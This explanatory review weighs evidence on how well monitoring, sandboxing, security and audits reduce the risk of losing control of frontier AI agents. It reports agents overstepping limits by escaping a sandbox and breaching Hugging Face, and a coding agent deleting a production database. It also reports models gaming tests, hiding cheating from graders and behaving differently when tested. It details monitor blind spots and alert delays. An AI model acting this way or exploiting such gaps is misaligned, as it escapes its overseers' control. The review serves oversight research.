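# Evidence on how well control, monitoring and sandboxing reduce the risk of losing control of frontier AI

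## Loss of control and the safeguards against it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind increasingly run them as agents, which plan tasks, write and execute code, use the web and delegate work to other agents with little human supervision. Much of this is internal deployment, in which a developer uses its own models, often unreleased ones, in its research and operations. Internal deployment can give an agent write access to the developer's code and infrastructure, and potentially to the pipelines that train and test the next model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors from AI companies, governments, universities and civil society, describes the use of internal models across whole organisations, including for safety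 evaluation and oversight.

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developer or user did not intend. A familiar form is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training or on a test in a way its designers did not intend. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's effective control, and a misaligned agent with enough ability and access might cause this. Developers try to prevent it with monitoring, isolated computing environments, security measures and outside review. How well these safeguards work depends partly on what counts as loss of control, which has no agreed definition.

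### How far the definitions differ

Two definitions of loss of control are especially authoritative because both came out of long consultations. The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which guides developers in complying with the EU AI Act, defines it as covering risks from humans losing "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs and 29 governments back, uses a much stricter definition, under which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts the report's wording.

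In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) applied the Code's definition of loss of control and the report's definition from the previous year to a real case, in which a coding agent wiped an entire production database despite instructions not to change anything. The event fits the Code's definition because the user could not reliably direct the agent, but it falls outside the report's because regaining control was simple. They add that even a model that cheats to get a better test score arguably counts under the Code.

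Some definitions are wider still. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that two US senators introduced in September 2025, lists loss-of-control scenarios, which Stix and colleagues quote in full. They include a system that behaves contrary to its instructions and one that operates beyond its intended scope, and only the last item mentions harm to humanity. Read literally, the list would cover a spreadsheet assistant that edits the wrong column. A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the term "poorly defined to date", and the paper itself says that a chatbot that gets round a guardrail is technically a case of loss of control.

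Loss of control has happened many times under the wide definitions but never under the narrow one. Researchers who use the wide definitions can count cases and test whether safeguards make them rarer or shorter. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The intrusion ended within days, and it fits the Code's definition but almost certainly not the report's. Under the narrow definition, the evidence is only indirect. It consists of small lapses that might resemble the start of something worse, and tests of the abilities that something worse would need. A safeguard that stops nine in ten small lapses could do much better or much worse against a rare, severe event with a different cause.

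Stix and colleagues sort events into three categories by severity and persistence. A *deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience but less than about $1.4 billion in damage, a threshold they take from a US national risk assessment and adjust for inflation. *Bounded* loss of control does great damage and is hard, though possible, to contain. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as with human extinction. The dollar threshold is rough, because in the 130 works they reviewed they found only 12 scenarios concrete enough to estimate the damage in dollars.

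None of these definitions includes a time limit. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) adds one for internal deployment. It defines loss of control as the point at which humans can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt AI systems' changes to code, infrastructure, evaluation or deployment in time to prevent serious harm. Under this definition, a correct alert that arrives after the damage still counts as a failure.

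### Alignment and control

Alignment is the attempt to give a model the right goals. Control measures are safeguards that limit what the model can do, and are meant to prevent serious harm even if it is misaligned. A developer's control team builds and tests these safeguards. Banks take both approaches with their employees, trying to hire honest people but also counting the till and giving nobody sole access to the vault.

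Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, describe alignment with the developer's intentions as sufficient for control but not necessary. On their view, a perfectly aligned system stays controllable, but a misaligned one may too if the safeguards are strong enough. They warn that what counts as strong enough depends on how capable the system is, and that researchers dispute whether any safeguards would suffice for a highly capable one. Alignment may also not be sufficient. Stix and colleagues argue that malfunctions would still occur occasionally even if someone solved alignment, and that a malfunction could also cause a loss of control. For example, an aligned agent can still misread an instruction and delete the wrong files.

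If an agent works for a month without incident, the safeguards may have stopped a harmful action, or the agent may never have attempted one. In the second case, the month provides no evidence about whether the safeguards would work. Evidence about control therefore has to come from cases where a model did attempt something harmful, or from tests that simulate such a model.

### What the safeguards do, and when

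A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep a model's actions from reaching other systems. Developers use sandboxes for tests, where they may ask a model to attack a mock network, and for ordinary agent work, to limit the effects of mistakes. Sandboxing is a preventive measure that, if it works, does so regardless of the model's motives. It is less clear how widely developers use sandboxes. Carlucci and colleagues, who reconstructed a generic developer's safeguards mostly from public documents, assume only that some agents run under such restrictions.

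Security measures are also mostly preventive. They protect the things a misaligned agent would need, such as credentials, computing power, the right to change code, and the model's own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Carlucci and colleagues assume a set of measures that includes limits on how fast data can leave the network, a requirement that more than one person approve sensitive access, and human review of agent-written code before it joins the codebase.

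Monitoring is a form of detection in which a monitor, often another AI model, reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and raises alerts. Monitors often read the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers or acts, but the *Singapore Consensus* cautions that this text does not always reflect how the model reached its decision. Two figures describe a monitor's performance: its recall, the share of truly harmful cases that it flags, and its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless cases that it flags. Either figure is little use alone, since a monitor that flags everything has perfect recall but also flags every harmless case. A monitor that can block an action before it takes effect is also a form of prevention, while the value of one that reads logs afterwards depends on how quickly someone responds to its alerts. Carlucci and colleagues found a monitoring delay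 of 30 minutes in the public material and question whether that is short enough, given how fast agents act.

Response requires people with the authority and the means to stop an agent. Gruetzemacher, who writes about catastrophic cases, divides it into containment, which halts the incident, and neutralisation, which removes the cause before containment is lifted. If the cause remains, lifting containment restores the conditions that led to the incident. A company contains an agent largely by using security measures to revoke its credentials and cut its connections. Carlucci and colleagues found that public documents describe the authority to pause or restrict a deployment without naming who holds it, though they acknowledge that there may be an undisclosed holder. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses the term "rogue deployment" for a set of agents running autonomously without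 human knowledge or permission. This is one of the outcomes that prevention, detection and response should jointly rule out.

In an outside audit, people independent of the developer verify whether the other safeguards exist and work as described. The most thorough form is an embedded assessment, in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still found few external assessments of whether developers comply with their own safety frameworks, and no standardised audits. An audit does not itself stop an attack, so it lowers the risk only when a developer or regulator acts on its findings.

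### A chain of four steps

For a misaligned agent to cause serious harm, four things have to happen in order:

*risk = chance of a harmful attempt × chance that prevention fails × chance that detection comes too late × chance that the response fails*

Each chance is conditional on the steps before it. For example, the third factor is the chance that an attempt is detected late, given that it has already got past prevention. That chance may differ a lot from the monitor's average record. Alignment work addresses the first factor, and control measures address the other three.

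Suppose that prevention, detection and response each fail 1 time in 10 against a typical attempt. Multiplying the three rates gives harm in 1 attempt in 1,000. But the attempts that beat prevention are more likely to come from a capable agent, or by a route nobody foresaw. If detection and response each fail half the time against those, 1 in 40 of all attempts leads to harm, which is 25 times the earlier rate. The risk also grows with the number of attempts. Even at 1 in 1,000, a thousand independent attempts carry about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success.

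Because single safeguards are imperfect, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* argues for "defence-in-depth", which means using several layers at once, such as a safety-trained model behind filters and monitors. A second layer adds less protection if it tends to fail at the same moments as the first.

Take two safeguards that each fail 1 time in 10. If the failures are independent, both fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of the time, or once in 100. Now suppose that a shared fault defeats both 1 time in 20, while each safeguard still fails 1 time in 10 overall. Out of 100 cases, the shared fault accounts for 5 of each safeguard's 10 failures. The other 5 fall among the remaining 95 cases, where each safeguard therefore fails at a rate of 5/95. If those remaining failures are independent of one another, the chance that both safeguards fail is

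*0.05 + 0.95 × (5/95)² ≈ 0.053*

or about 5.3 times in 100. Someone who tested each safeguard separately would measure the same 1 in 10 in both situations, and by assuming independence would understate the joint failure rate about fivefold.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several safeguards at once. A network error might open a sandbox and also cut off the logs that the monitor reads. A monitor built on the same model as the agent it watches might share that agent's blind spots. Carlucci and colleagues conclude that ordinary variation in daily operations can also gradually erode the safeguards' independence without any one control breaking.

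Nobody can yet put defensible numbers into the chain for severe loss of control. Carlucci and colleagues give three reasons: researchers have no established way to break the path to such an event into measurable steps, there are no catastrophic precedents from which to estimate a rate, and tests of a model's propensity to attempt harm are too immature to supply the first factor. The chain is more useful as a checklist, because it shows which factor a finding concerns and makes it harder to present a good result on one factor as a low overall risk. It omits the possibility that people gradually hand decisions to AI systems until they can no longer take them back, which would involve no attempt for a monitor to catch.

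### What each kind of evidence can show

Testers can measure recall directly in a controlled test, because they planted the harmful cases and know how many there were. But the result holds only for the sort of case they thought to plant. Uuk and colleagues grade tests on construct validity (whether a test measures what it claims to measure), content validity (whether it covers all of it) and external validity (whether the result carries over to real use). They graded 19 studies of properties that could contribute to loss of control, in models available up to mid-2025, and none achieved high external validity. They suspect that nobody could responsibly run a fully realistic test for the most dangerous properties. These studies tested models, not safeguards, but a test of a monitor in a mock company has the same weakness.

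Tests are less reliable when a model recognises that it is being tested, because this evaluation awareness can change its behaviour. The *Singapore Consensus* gives the example of Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, which saw so much evaluation awareness in Anthropic's Claude 4.6 that it concluded its own tests could not offer reliable evidence of the model's alignment. Even without evaluation awareness, a model might do worse things than testers find. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's evaluations missed that GPT-4o flattered users so much that it affirmed some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm.

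An incident proves that a failure can happen outside the laboratory, and a well-documented one also shows which step failed. Incidents can't be used to estimate how often such failures happen, because nobody knows how many similar attempts failed or went unnoticed. The warning scale in *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) separates laboratory findings from incidents in real use. The world is at level 1 when researchers have seen worrying behaviour only in controlled settings, level 2 when there have been isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 when there is a consistent pattern across several deployments.

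Unlike tests, records of live monitoring cover large volumes of real work, but they don't show the harmful actions that the monitor missed. If 10 of a million agent actions are harmful, a monitor that catches 90 per cent of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless ones will raise about 1,009 alerts, of which 9 are real. A tired reviewer could easily dismiss those 9 along with the false alarms. If the developer then reports no serious cases, the reader cannot tell whether there were none. Random checks of actions that the monitor passed help somewhat. If reviewers examine 3,000 of them and find nothing harmful, they can be 95 per cent confident that harmful actions make up less than about 1 in 1,000 of those the monitor passed, provided they would recognise one. That limit is still far above the rate of 10 in a million in this example.

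Auditors can test claims that outsiders otherwise take on trust, such as whether a monitor covers the systems a developer names. An audit is limited by the auditors' access, and it describes the company only at the time of the review. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. It can cover situations that nobody can test, but any weakness in its premises weakens its conclusion. For example, if its author multiplies two failure rates as though they were independent when the failures share a cause, the result omits the risk from that shared cause.

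Calling any of these safeguards "effective" means that it is better than some alternative, which is often left unstated. A monitor can look excellent compared with no monitoring but add little to a human code review that already catches the same cases. In the worked example, adding the second safeguard cuts failures from 10 in 100 to 1 in 100 if the two are independent, but only to 5.3 in 100 if they share a fault, even though the second safeguard's own failure rate is the same in both cases. Safeguards look worse when the alternative is not running the agent at all. They also change what people do. A developer who trusts its monitor may give agents more access and more work, so that the total risk rises even though the risk per action falls.

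## Controlled tests of monitors and other safeguards

Most published figures on how well monitors work come from tests that developers ran on their own systems. OpenAI released the most detailed set after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents were working on ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI was not running its monitors for misaligned behaviour on that evaluation and had left out several safeguards that apply to its customers' agents. It could therefore use the record of the incident to test what those safeguards would have done.

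### Replaying the July intrusion

In a replay test, a developer runs the record of a past incident through a monitor to see when it raises an alert. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes such a test of the monitoring that the company expanded after the intrusion. Business Today reports that in the test, the new monitoring alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. In its August technical report on the incident, OpenAI had said only that the alert would have come more than a day before the breach.

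This is good evidence that the agents' behaviour was recognisable early and that a monitor running on the evaluation could have caught it. It is much weaker evidence that monitoring would catch the next incident, because OpenAI expanded the monitoring in response to this intrusion and knew exactly what the intrusion looked like. OpenAI acknowledges in the technical report that it improved recall on these types of behaviour "with the benefit of hindsight" for its retrospective transcript reviews. Those reviews are separate from the live monitors, but OpenAI worked on both knowing about this incident.

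One incident is also a very small sample, since a monitor that catches only half of all escapes would pass a one-case test half the time. To be 95 per cent confident that a monitor catches more than 90 per cent of escapes, a tester would need it to catch 29 independent cases in a row, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. OpenAI has at least one case that it did not pick in hindsight, because the monitoring flagged a real escape within 15 minutes during a training run in September.

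Nobody outside OpenAI has published a check of the replay, as the technology news site Diario TI points out. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control misaligned AI, tested OpenAI's monitoring over the summer, but they assessed the version in place up to 21 July, before the expansion.

The 30-hour lead depends on which event it is counted from. OpenAI's technical report records agents gaining internet access that they should not have had as early as 26 May, more than six weeks before the breach. The lead is only useful if someone acts on the alert. According to Diario TI, false alarms prevent OpenAI from paging staff around the clock for all its workloads, so only alerts on frontier training can page someone at any hour, and alerts on most other traffic wait for working hours. An evaluation like the one in July appears to belong with the other traffic. An alert at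 five in the afternoon that waits until nine the next morning uses up 16 of the 30 hours. An alert at five on a Friday would wait 64 hours, until after the breach was over.

### The production set-up and the action reviewer

After the incident, OpenAI also tested whether the models would have behaved differently in the set-up its customers use. It built an evaluation that measures how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure outside its assigned task while working on ExploitGym. It then compared the short, generic instructions it gives research models with its production harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) and system prompt (the model's standing instructions). With the production versions, the rate of these attempts fell to less than 1 per cent of its baseline level.

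OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary and writes that the propensity "can" drop this far, which may describe its better results rather than the average. The technical report also describes the tested harness inconsistently, as ChatGPT's in one passage and as that of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in another.

The remaining risk depends on the starting rate as well as the relative drop. If 200 of 1,000 agents attack outside infrastructure under the generic instructions, 2 would still do so after a hundredfold drop. In July the agents passed credentials and techniques to one another, so the rest could use what one discovered. Under those conditions, the risk of a breach would fall by a much smaller proportion than the number of agents attempting one.

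The production system prompt encourages agents to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions, but it only works on a model that follows it. The experiment is therefore evidence about one part of the four-step chain, the chance of a harmful attempt. It suggests that models that cheat to finish a task will mostly stop when told clearly where the limits are. There is no reason to expect the same drop in attempts from a model that knows the limits and is trying to get past them, which is the case control measures are meant for.

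The production set-up was also missing where the incident happened, because OpenAI often runs research workloads without production safeguards and deliberately leaves some out of capability tests to measure what a model can do without restrictions. Outsiders have had little chance to repeat the experiment. METR and Redwood staff spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour, but they could not query the model involved, according to Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*.

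The action reviewer is closer to a true control measure because it can stop an agent that ignores its instructions. It is a separate model that examines tool calls requiring elevated permissions before they take effect, and either asks the user to confirm the call or blocks it. OpenAI ran it on recorded sessions from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one, which suggests that it would have interrupted every tested session at least once.

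However, "most" could mean 51 per cent or 99 per cent, and a recording cannot show what an agent would have tried after being blocked. OpenAI found that the models rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task and often turned to more out-of-bounds methods as they went on. If blocked, they might have stopped or looked for an action that the reviewer would allow. Finding out would require a live test in which the reviewer blocks actions.

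OpenAI also says that its production filters against dangerous cyber requests would have flagged the agents' high-risk ExploitGym work as unsafe. This is almost guaranteed, because the evaluation asks for working exploits. A filter that flags the whole exercise does little to distinguish an agent attacking its assigned target from one attacking another company.

### Known failures and new ones

Diario TI reports that OpenAI has not published numerical detection rates for its monitors. Anthropic says it reliably detects about 90 per cent of known reward hacks. This figure is useful because reward hacking is common and can lead to worse behaviour, as it did in July, when the agents went looking for the evaluation's answers. But it covers only hacks that Anthropic already knew about, and nobody can calculate the rate for hacks it has not yet found.

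The unknown share can make a large difference. Suppose that a quarter of all reward hacks are of kinds that nobody has catalogued, and that the monitor catches 30 per cent of those. Its overall recall is then

*0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75*

or 75 per cent. These inputs are invented, but the unknown share is not zero. While investigating the July incident, OpenAI found new ways in which the models involved had been gaming their tasks during training, some of which had earned the models a reward at the time.

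Reward hacks are also an imperfect stand-in for the actions that matter most. OpenAI reports that the vast majority of cheating involves finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history, and that cheats are hard to distinguish from clever shortcuts. A monitor that detects such cheating very well could still be poor at detecting deliberate sabotage, which is rarer and might look quite different.

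*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company gave some staff access to a model trained for long tasks, saw failures that its existing tests had not captured, and paused access. OpenAI then built new evaluations and a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. It tested the monitor by replaying a small set of the sessions in which the model had misbehaved. This is a sensible way to make sure that a known failure does not recur, but it has the same design as the Hugging Face replay and the same main weakness, which is that the test cases are the ones that prompted the safeguard.

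Developers can partly avoid this problem by testing on cases they did not use to build the monitor. OpenAI now uses simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts alongside recorded incidents. Tuning can still distort comparisons between monitors. In OpenAI's tests, monitors built on its GPT-5.6 Sol model caught significantly more cases than those built on two sibling models, Terra and Luna, but the company acknowledges that this was partly because it had optimised the monitor's instructions for Sol.

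Another approach is to look for signs of misbehaviour inside the model instead of matching its actions against known types. Goodfire, which sells tools for studying the internals of AI models, reports in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking. It built probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect this signal. If the same signal accompanies new kinds of hacks, probes could catch those that a monitor with a list of known hacks would miss.

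OpenAI uses probes as the first stage of its monitoring, but it is still evaluating whether they detect unfamiliar forms of misalignment. As a precaution, it sends a random 5 per cent of the traffic that the probes did not flag to the next stage. This gives the company some information about what the probes miss. If they miss a certain kind of behaviour every time, the chance that at least one of *n* cases lands in the sample is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, so it takes 14 cases for the chance to exceed one half. The sample would quickly include examples of a widespread blind spot, but a single serious attempt would have only a 5 per cent chance of being included.

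### What 90 per cent recall means in use

In the earlier example, a monitor with 90 per cent recall raised 9 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones. If each alert concerns a whole session and takes a person ten minutes to check, checking them all would take about 168 hours, or more than four working weeks.

Developers therefore add further stages between the monitor and the people. In OpenAI's system, a reviewer model reads what the probes pass on, and an investigating agent reconstructs the more worrying cases. For sensitive work, another automated stage compares the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert someone. If the example had one additional stage that caught 90 per cent of the real alerts it received and wrongly passed on 5 per cent of the false ones, about 8 real alerts and 50 false ones would remain, which a person could check in under ten hours.

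The second stage lowers overall recall because it loses about 1 of the 9 real cases. A harmful case has to be passed on by every stage before a person sees it. If three stages each pass on 95 per cent of the harmful cases they receive, only about 86 per cent (0.95³) reach a person. In defence-in-depth, extra layers make it harder for an attack to succeed, because it has to beat every layer. A developer that describes its monitoring as "layered" could mean either arrangement.

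Recall in a test also doesn't account for harmful sessions that never reach the monitor in practice. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports that METR estimated only about 75 to 94 per cent of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring. If harmful sessions were spread evenly across that traffic, a monitor with 90 per cent recall in a test would catch 68 to 85 per cent of them in practice.

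So far each harmful session has counted as a single event. An agent that wants something may try many times. With 90 per cent recall, the chance that a monitor misses at least one of 20 independent attempts is

*1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88*

or 88 per cent. Read alone, this makes the monitor look almost useless. But the chance that it misses all 20 is 0.1²⁰, which is effectively zero, so the developer almost certainly gets an alert as well.

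The chance of harm depends on whether the first alert stops the agent. Suppose that a single unnoticed attempt is enough to cause harm. If the first alert ends the agent's run, harm occurs only when the monitor misses the first attempt, which has a 10 per cent chance. If nobody acts on the alerts, the chance of harm is 88 per cent. The monitor is the same in both cases, so the nearly ninefold difference comes entirely from the response to alerts. In late June, OpenAI had an alert of this kind when a security tool flagged activity linked to an ExploitGym evaluation, but the staff on call advised that the run need not stop.

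A fast agent makes the 10 per cent figure harder to reach. If it makes an attempt every minute and people need half an hour to intervene, it finishes all 20 attempts before they can stop it. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, and it is working on an automatic pause for when nobody responds. Stopping one agent may also not be enough if other agents have the same information.

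The assumption that misses are independent matters most. A monitor that misses 1 attempt in 10 at random will quickly catch an agent that keeps trying, but if the misses come from a blind spot, the monitor may miss every attempt by an agent that happens to work there. In the extreme case, where an agent's attempts are either all visible to the monitor or all invisible, the chance of no alert after 20 attempts is still 10 per cent. Average recall is the same for both monitors, so testers would also have to report which attempts the monitor missed and whether they had something in common.

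### When a model recognises the test

Some of these experiments depend on how a live model behaves during a test, so evaluation awareness can distort them. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, published by Apollo Research and OpenAI in September 2025, was an influential early demonstration. The researchers trained models to reason about rules against covert action before acting, and the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent in their tests. But the models' reasoning often showed that they recognised they were being tested for alignment. The researchers varied this awareness and found that more of it led to less covert behaviour, so some of the improvement might disappear in real use.

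Tests can make models look worse than they are, as well as better. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes a study of models with high rates of "metagaming", or reasoning about how a test will judge them. These models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, which OpenAI found somewhat surprising. Its experiments suggest that what a model thinks a test is for can help explain the gap. For example, a model might ignore a warning that it takes for part of a hacking exercise, but obey the same warning in a customer's codebase.

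Evaluation awareness can therefore bias a result in either direction, so lowering every score would not correct for it. Models that scored better in OpenAI's study still tended to do better in production, which suggests that a test may rank two models correctly even when it gets the rate of misbehaviour wrong, but deciding whether a safeguard is sufficient requires knowing the rate.

This problem may affect the hundredfold drop. The production prompt told the model to stay within bounds, but it may also have made the situation look more like ordinary work than a test, so the instructions may account for only part of the drop. Replay tests largely avoid this problem because they use a record of past behaviour, which the model can't change. Their weakness is that the record comes from one setting, which in July was itself an evaluation.

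Making tests more realistic helps for a while. OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details, and has different models continue them while another language model simulates the tools' responses. Inconsistencies in those responses can still show a model that it is being tested, and a setting that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's system card, as quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

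### When the reasoning is harder to read

Some of these cases were easy to detect for monitors that read a model's chain of thought. OpenAI found that the models in the July incident were "highly explicit" in their reasoning when they tried to hide their cheating from the automated graders. Testing a monitor on replays of their transcripts therefore gives little indication of how it would perform on agents that don't write down what they are doing.

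Training can produce such agents by accident. If a model earns less reward whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct, it may learn to continue the misconduct without mentioning it in its reasoning. OpenAI has observed this effect in earlier research, so it does not change a model's reward when a training sample sets off its monitors. During training, language models called graders score a model's work, and their scores determine what training reinforces. OpenAI discovered that some graders had nevertheless been able to see the chain of thought during the training of several recent models.

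OpenAI concluded that accidentally grading its models' reasoning during training was unlikely to have made that reasoning much less readable. It showed Redwood Research an early draft, and Redwood's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees. OpenAI's two main findings were that seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and that a standard measure of how well monitors can read a model's reasoning stayed fairly constant through the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found that this measure was unaffected, but it did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

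Redwood's reviewer judged that this evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern caused by the mistake. The evidence rules out a large effect, but both measurements could have missed a small effect on something rare. In the review's example, a model mentions a power-seeking goal in 0.1 per cent of the sessions that the faulty grader scored, and the grader penalises it only in those cases. The grader scored 1.5 per cent of sessions for GPT-5.4 Thinking, so the penalty would affect 15 sessions in a million (0.015 × 0.001). The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently in error. The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal, and the general readability score would not change.

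How worrying this is depends on how much training it takes to teach a model such a habit. OpenAI ran experiments that put various amounts of pressure on the reasoning, and none of them changed it. All but one of these experiments affected more samples than the accident did in any released model. Redwood finds this evidence compelling for the properties OpenAI tested, but suspects that others, such as a rare admission of misaligned goals, could change at a different speed. It puts the chance that the models learned to suppress such admissions at perhaps 3 per cent. Even then, it expects that the reasoning would probably still reveal a damaging action as the model attempted it, so the larger loss would be early evidence of misalignment.

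The reviewer acknowledges that this assessment relies on trusting OpenAI. After seeing the review, OpenAI added answers to the most important questions, but the scale of its training remains a commercial secret, and the evidence would not convince someone who assumed that the company was reporting selectively. Anthropic made the same mistake, exposing reasoning to graders in 8 per cent of the training episodes for three of its models, including Claude Mythos. Redwood adds that other causes may matter more, such as training new models on the outputs of older ones whose reasoning had already become less reliable.

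OpenAI has released data and code from its readability tests and added results for several earlier models, so outsiders can now check some of this, although some of the tests rely on private data. *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) has since reported a decline in how well monitors can read that model's reasoning, and the GPT-6.2 system card reported a further decline in some tests. A recall figure measured on an earlier model may therefore be too high for its successor, even if the monitor has not changed.

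## Tests of what models can do against defences

A monitor's failure to catch some misbehaviour matters less if the model could not do much damage anyway. According to the inability argument, a model that cannot defeat ordinary defences poses little risk even if it attempts harm at every opportunity, because the chance that prevention fails, in the four-step chain, is close to zero. The argument is appealing because nobody has to know the model's aims. In November 2024 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published a template for making this argument about cyberattacks as part of a safety case.

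Failing a test shows that a model cannot cause a harm only if the harm requires the ability tested, the testers got the model's best effort, and the test is no harder than the real task. Testing on a simplified network without defenders makes a failure more informative, because a model that cannot take over an undefended network will not take over a defended one. If the model succeeds, the result is harder to interpret, because nobody knows how much difference defenders would have made.

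### From a weak network to a hardened one

AISI runs many of its tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack on a small company network, starting after the attacker has gained access. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first AI system to complete all the steps. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had succeeded in 6 of 10.

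Chance could easily account for the difference between 3 and 6 successes in so few attempts. The newer version also finished AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is stronger evidence of improvement because no model had finished that range before.

AISI also estimates the length of cyber tasks that the best models can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. With growth like this, the inability argument holds only for a limited time. If a dangerous attack required tasks four times as long as the best model can manage, two doublings would close the gap, which would take 9.4 months at the February rate.

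These tests are also becoming too easy to measure the limits of the models' ability. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six of the longest tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours. It did so even though AISI had capped the amount of text it could process so low that the results understate what models can do.

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not build in a route for the attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

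Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11. A model that succeeded less than 78 per cent of the time would have less than a 5 per cent chance of 12 successes in a row. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the previous generation, had no successes, so a developer who had relied on its failures to argue that its successor was safe would have been badly wrong.

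### What the simulations leave out

Zero Energy differs from a real company's network in many ways, and these differences do not all bias the result in the same direction. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists most of them.

| Difference from real conditions | Likely effect on the measured success rate |
|---|---|
| No security team to notice and respond | Too high |
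| One Windows security feature inactive, and no updates from September 2026 or later | Too high for a well-maintained network |
| An accidental head start inside the network | Too high for an outside attacker |
| The models' own cyber safeguards inactive | Too high for the public versions |
| Limited budgets, simple tools and no human guidance | Too low |
| No real users or ageing systems | Unclear, because there is less to search but also less to exploit |
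| No cloud services | Unclear |

The lack of a security team probably matters most. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6. A company that spotted either attack in the first hour would have had over 14 hours to stop it. The earlier ranges also had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would set off alerts, as AISI acknowledged in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. The models therefore had no reason to avoid detection, and might have been slower or less successful if they had tried.

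In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautions that the Zero Energy results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. The results don't support the inability argument either, because that argument needs evidence that a model would fail to evade such a team, and the test didn't include one.

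METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents in early 2026 as weaker at stealth and strategy, and unable to hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, but those agents came before Astra.

Tests that leave out defenders overstate what models can do, because real defenders limit an attacker's time by cutting it off. Capping how much text a model can process has the opposite effect. AISI allowed 40 times as much text on its earlier ranges as on its shorter tasks, and found that performance would probably still improve with more.

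The effect of the simulated network's lack of noise is harder to judge. In a real network, people log in and out all day, and there are forgotten machines and old software. This noise gives an attacker more to search through, but also more weak points and more activity to hide among. Haigh thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, so the lack of noise might make the test harder than attacking an ordinary company.

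How realistic a test's starting position is depends on whom the test is meant to represent. Mathur quotes AISI as listing initial access among the barriers between its test and a real attack, and for a criminal outside the company that barrier is substantial. But a developer's own agent already works inside the network, often with some credentials, so starting with access makes the test more realistic for loss of control during internal deployment.

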